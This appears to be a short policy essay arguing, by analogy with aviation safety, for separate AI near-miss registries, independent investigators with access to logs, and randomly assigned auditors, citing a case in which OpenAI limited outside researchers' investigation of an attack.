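Aviation separates the airlines, the regulators and the accident investigators. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), without that separation operators tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them. For AI, a body without the power to fine could collect reports of near misses. An independent registry could publish harmful failures, together with usage figures that the law would require developers to supply. A separate investigator would need a legal right to see logs and interview staff.

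The Hugging Face attack shows why outside investigators need more than the developer's permission. OpenAI allowed two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Mission Local reports that the company limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Readers may therefore learn little from the findings about how carefully OpenAI was run, even if the findings are accurate.

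Newly signed California laws establish a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and create a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. These auditors could check a random sample of entries and search the logs for failures that developers left out. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors will be tempted, as Arthur Andersen was, to overlook their clients' failures. The registry could instead assign auditors at random and charge the developers a fee. It would also need to record each auditor's errors and have someone other than that auditor check those entries.
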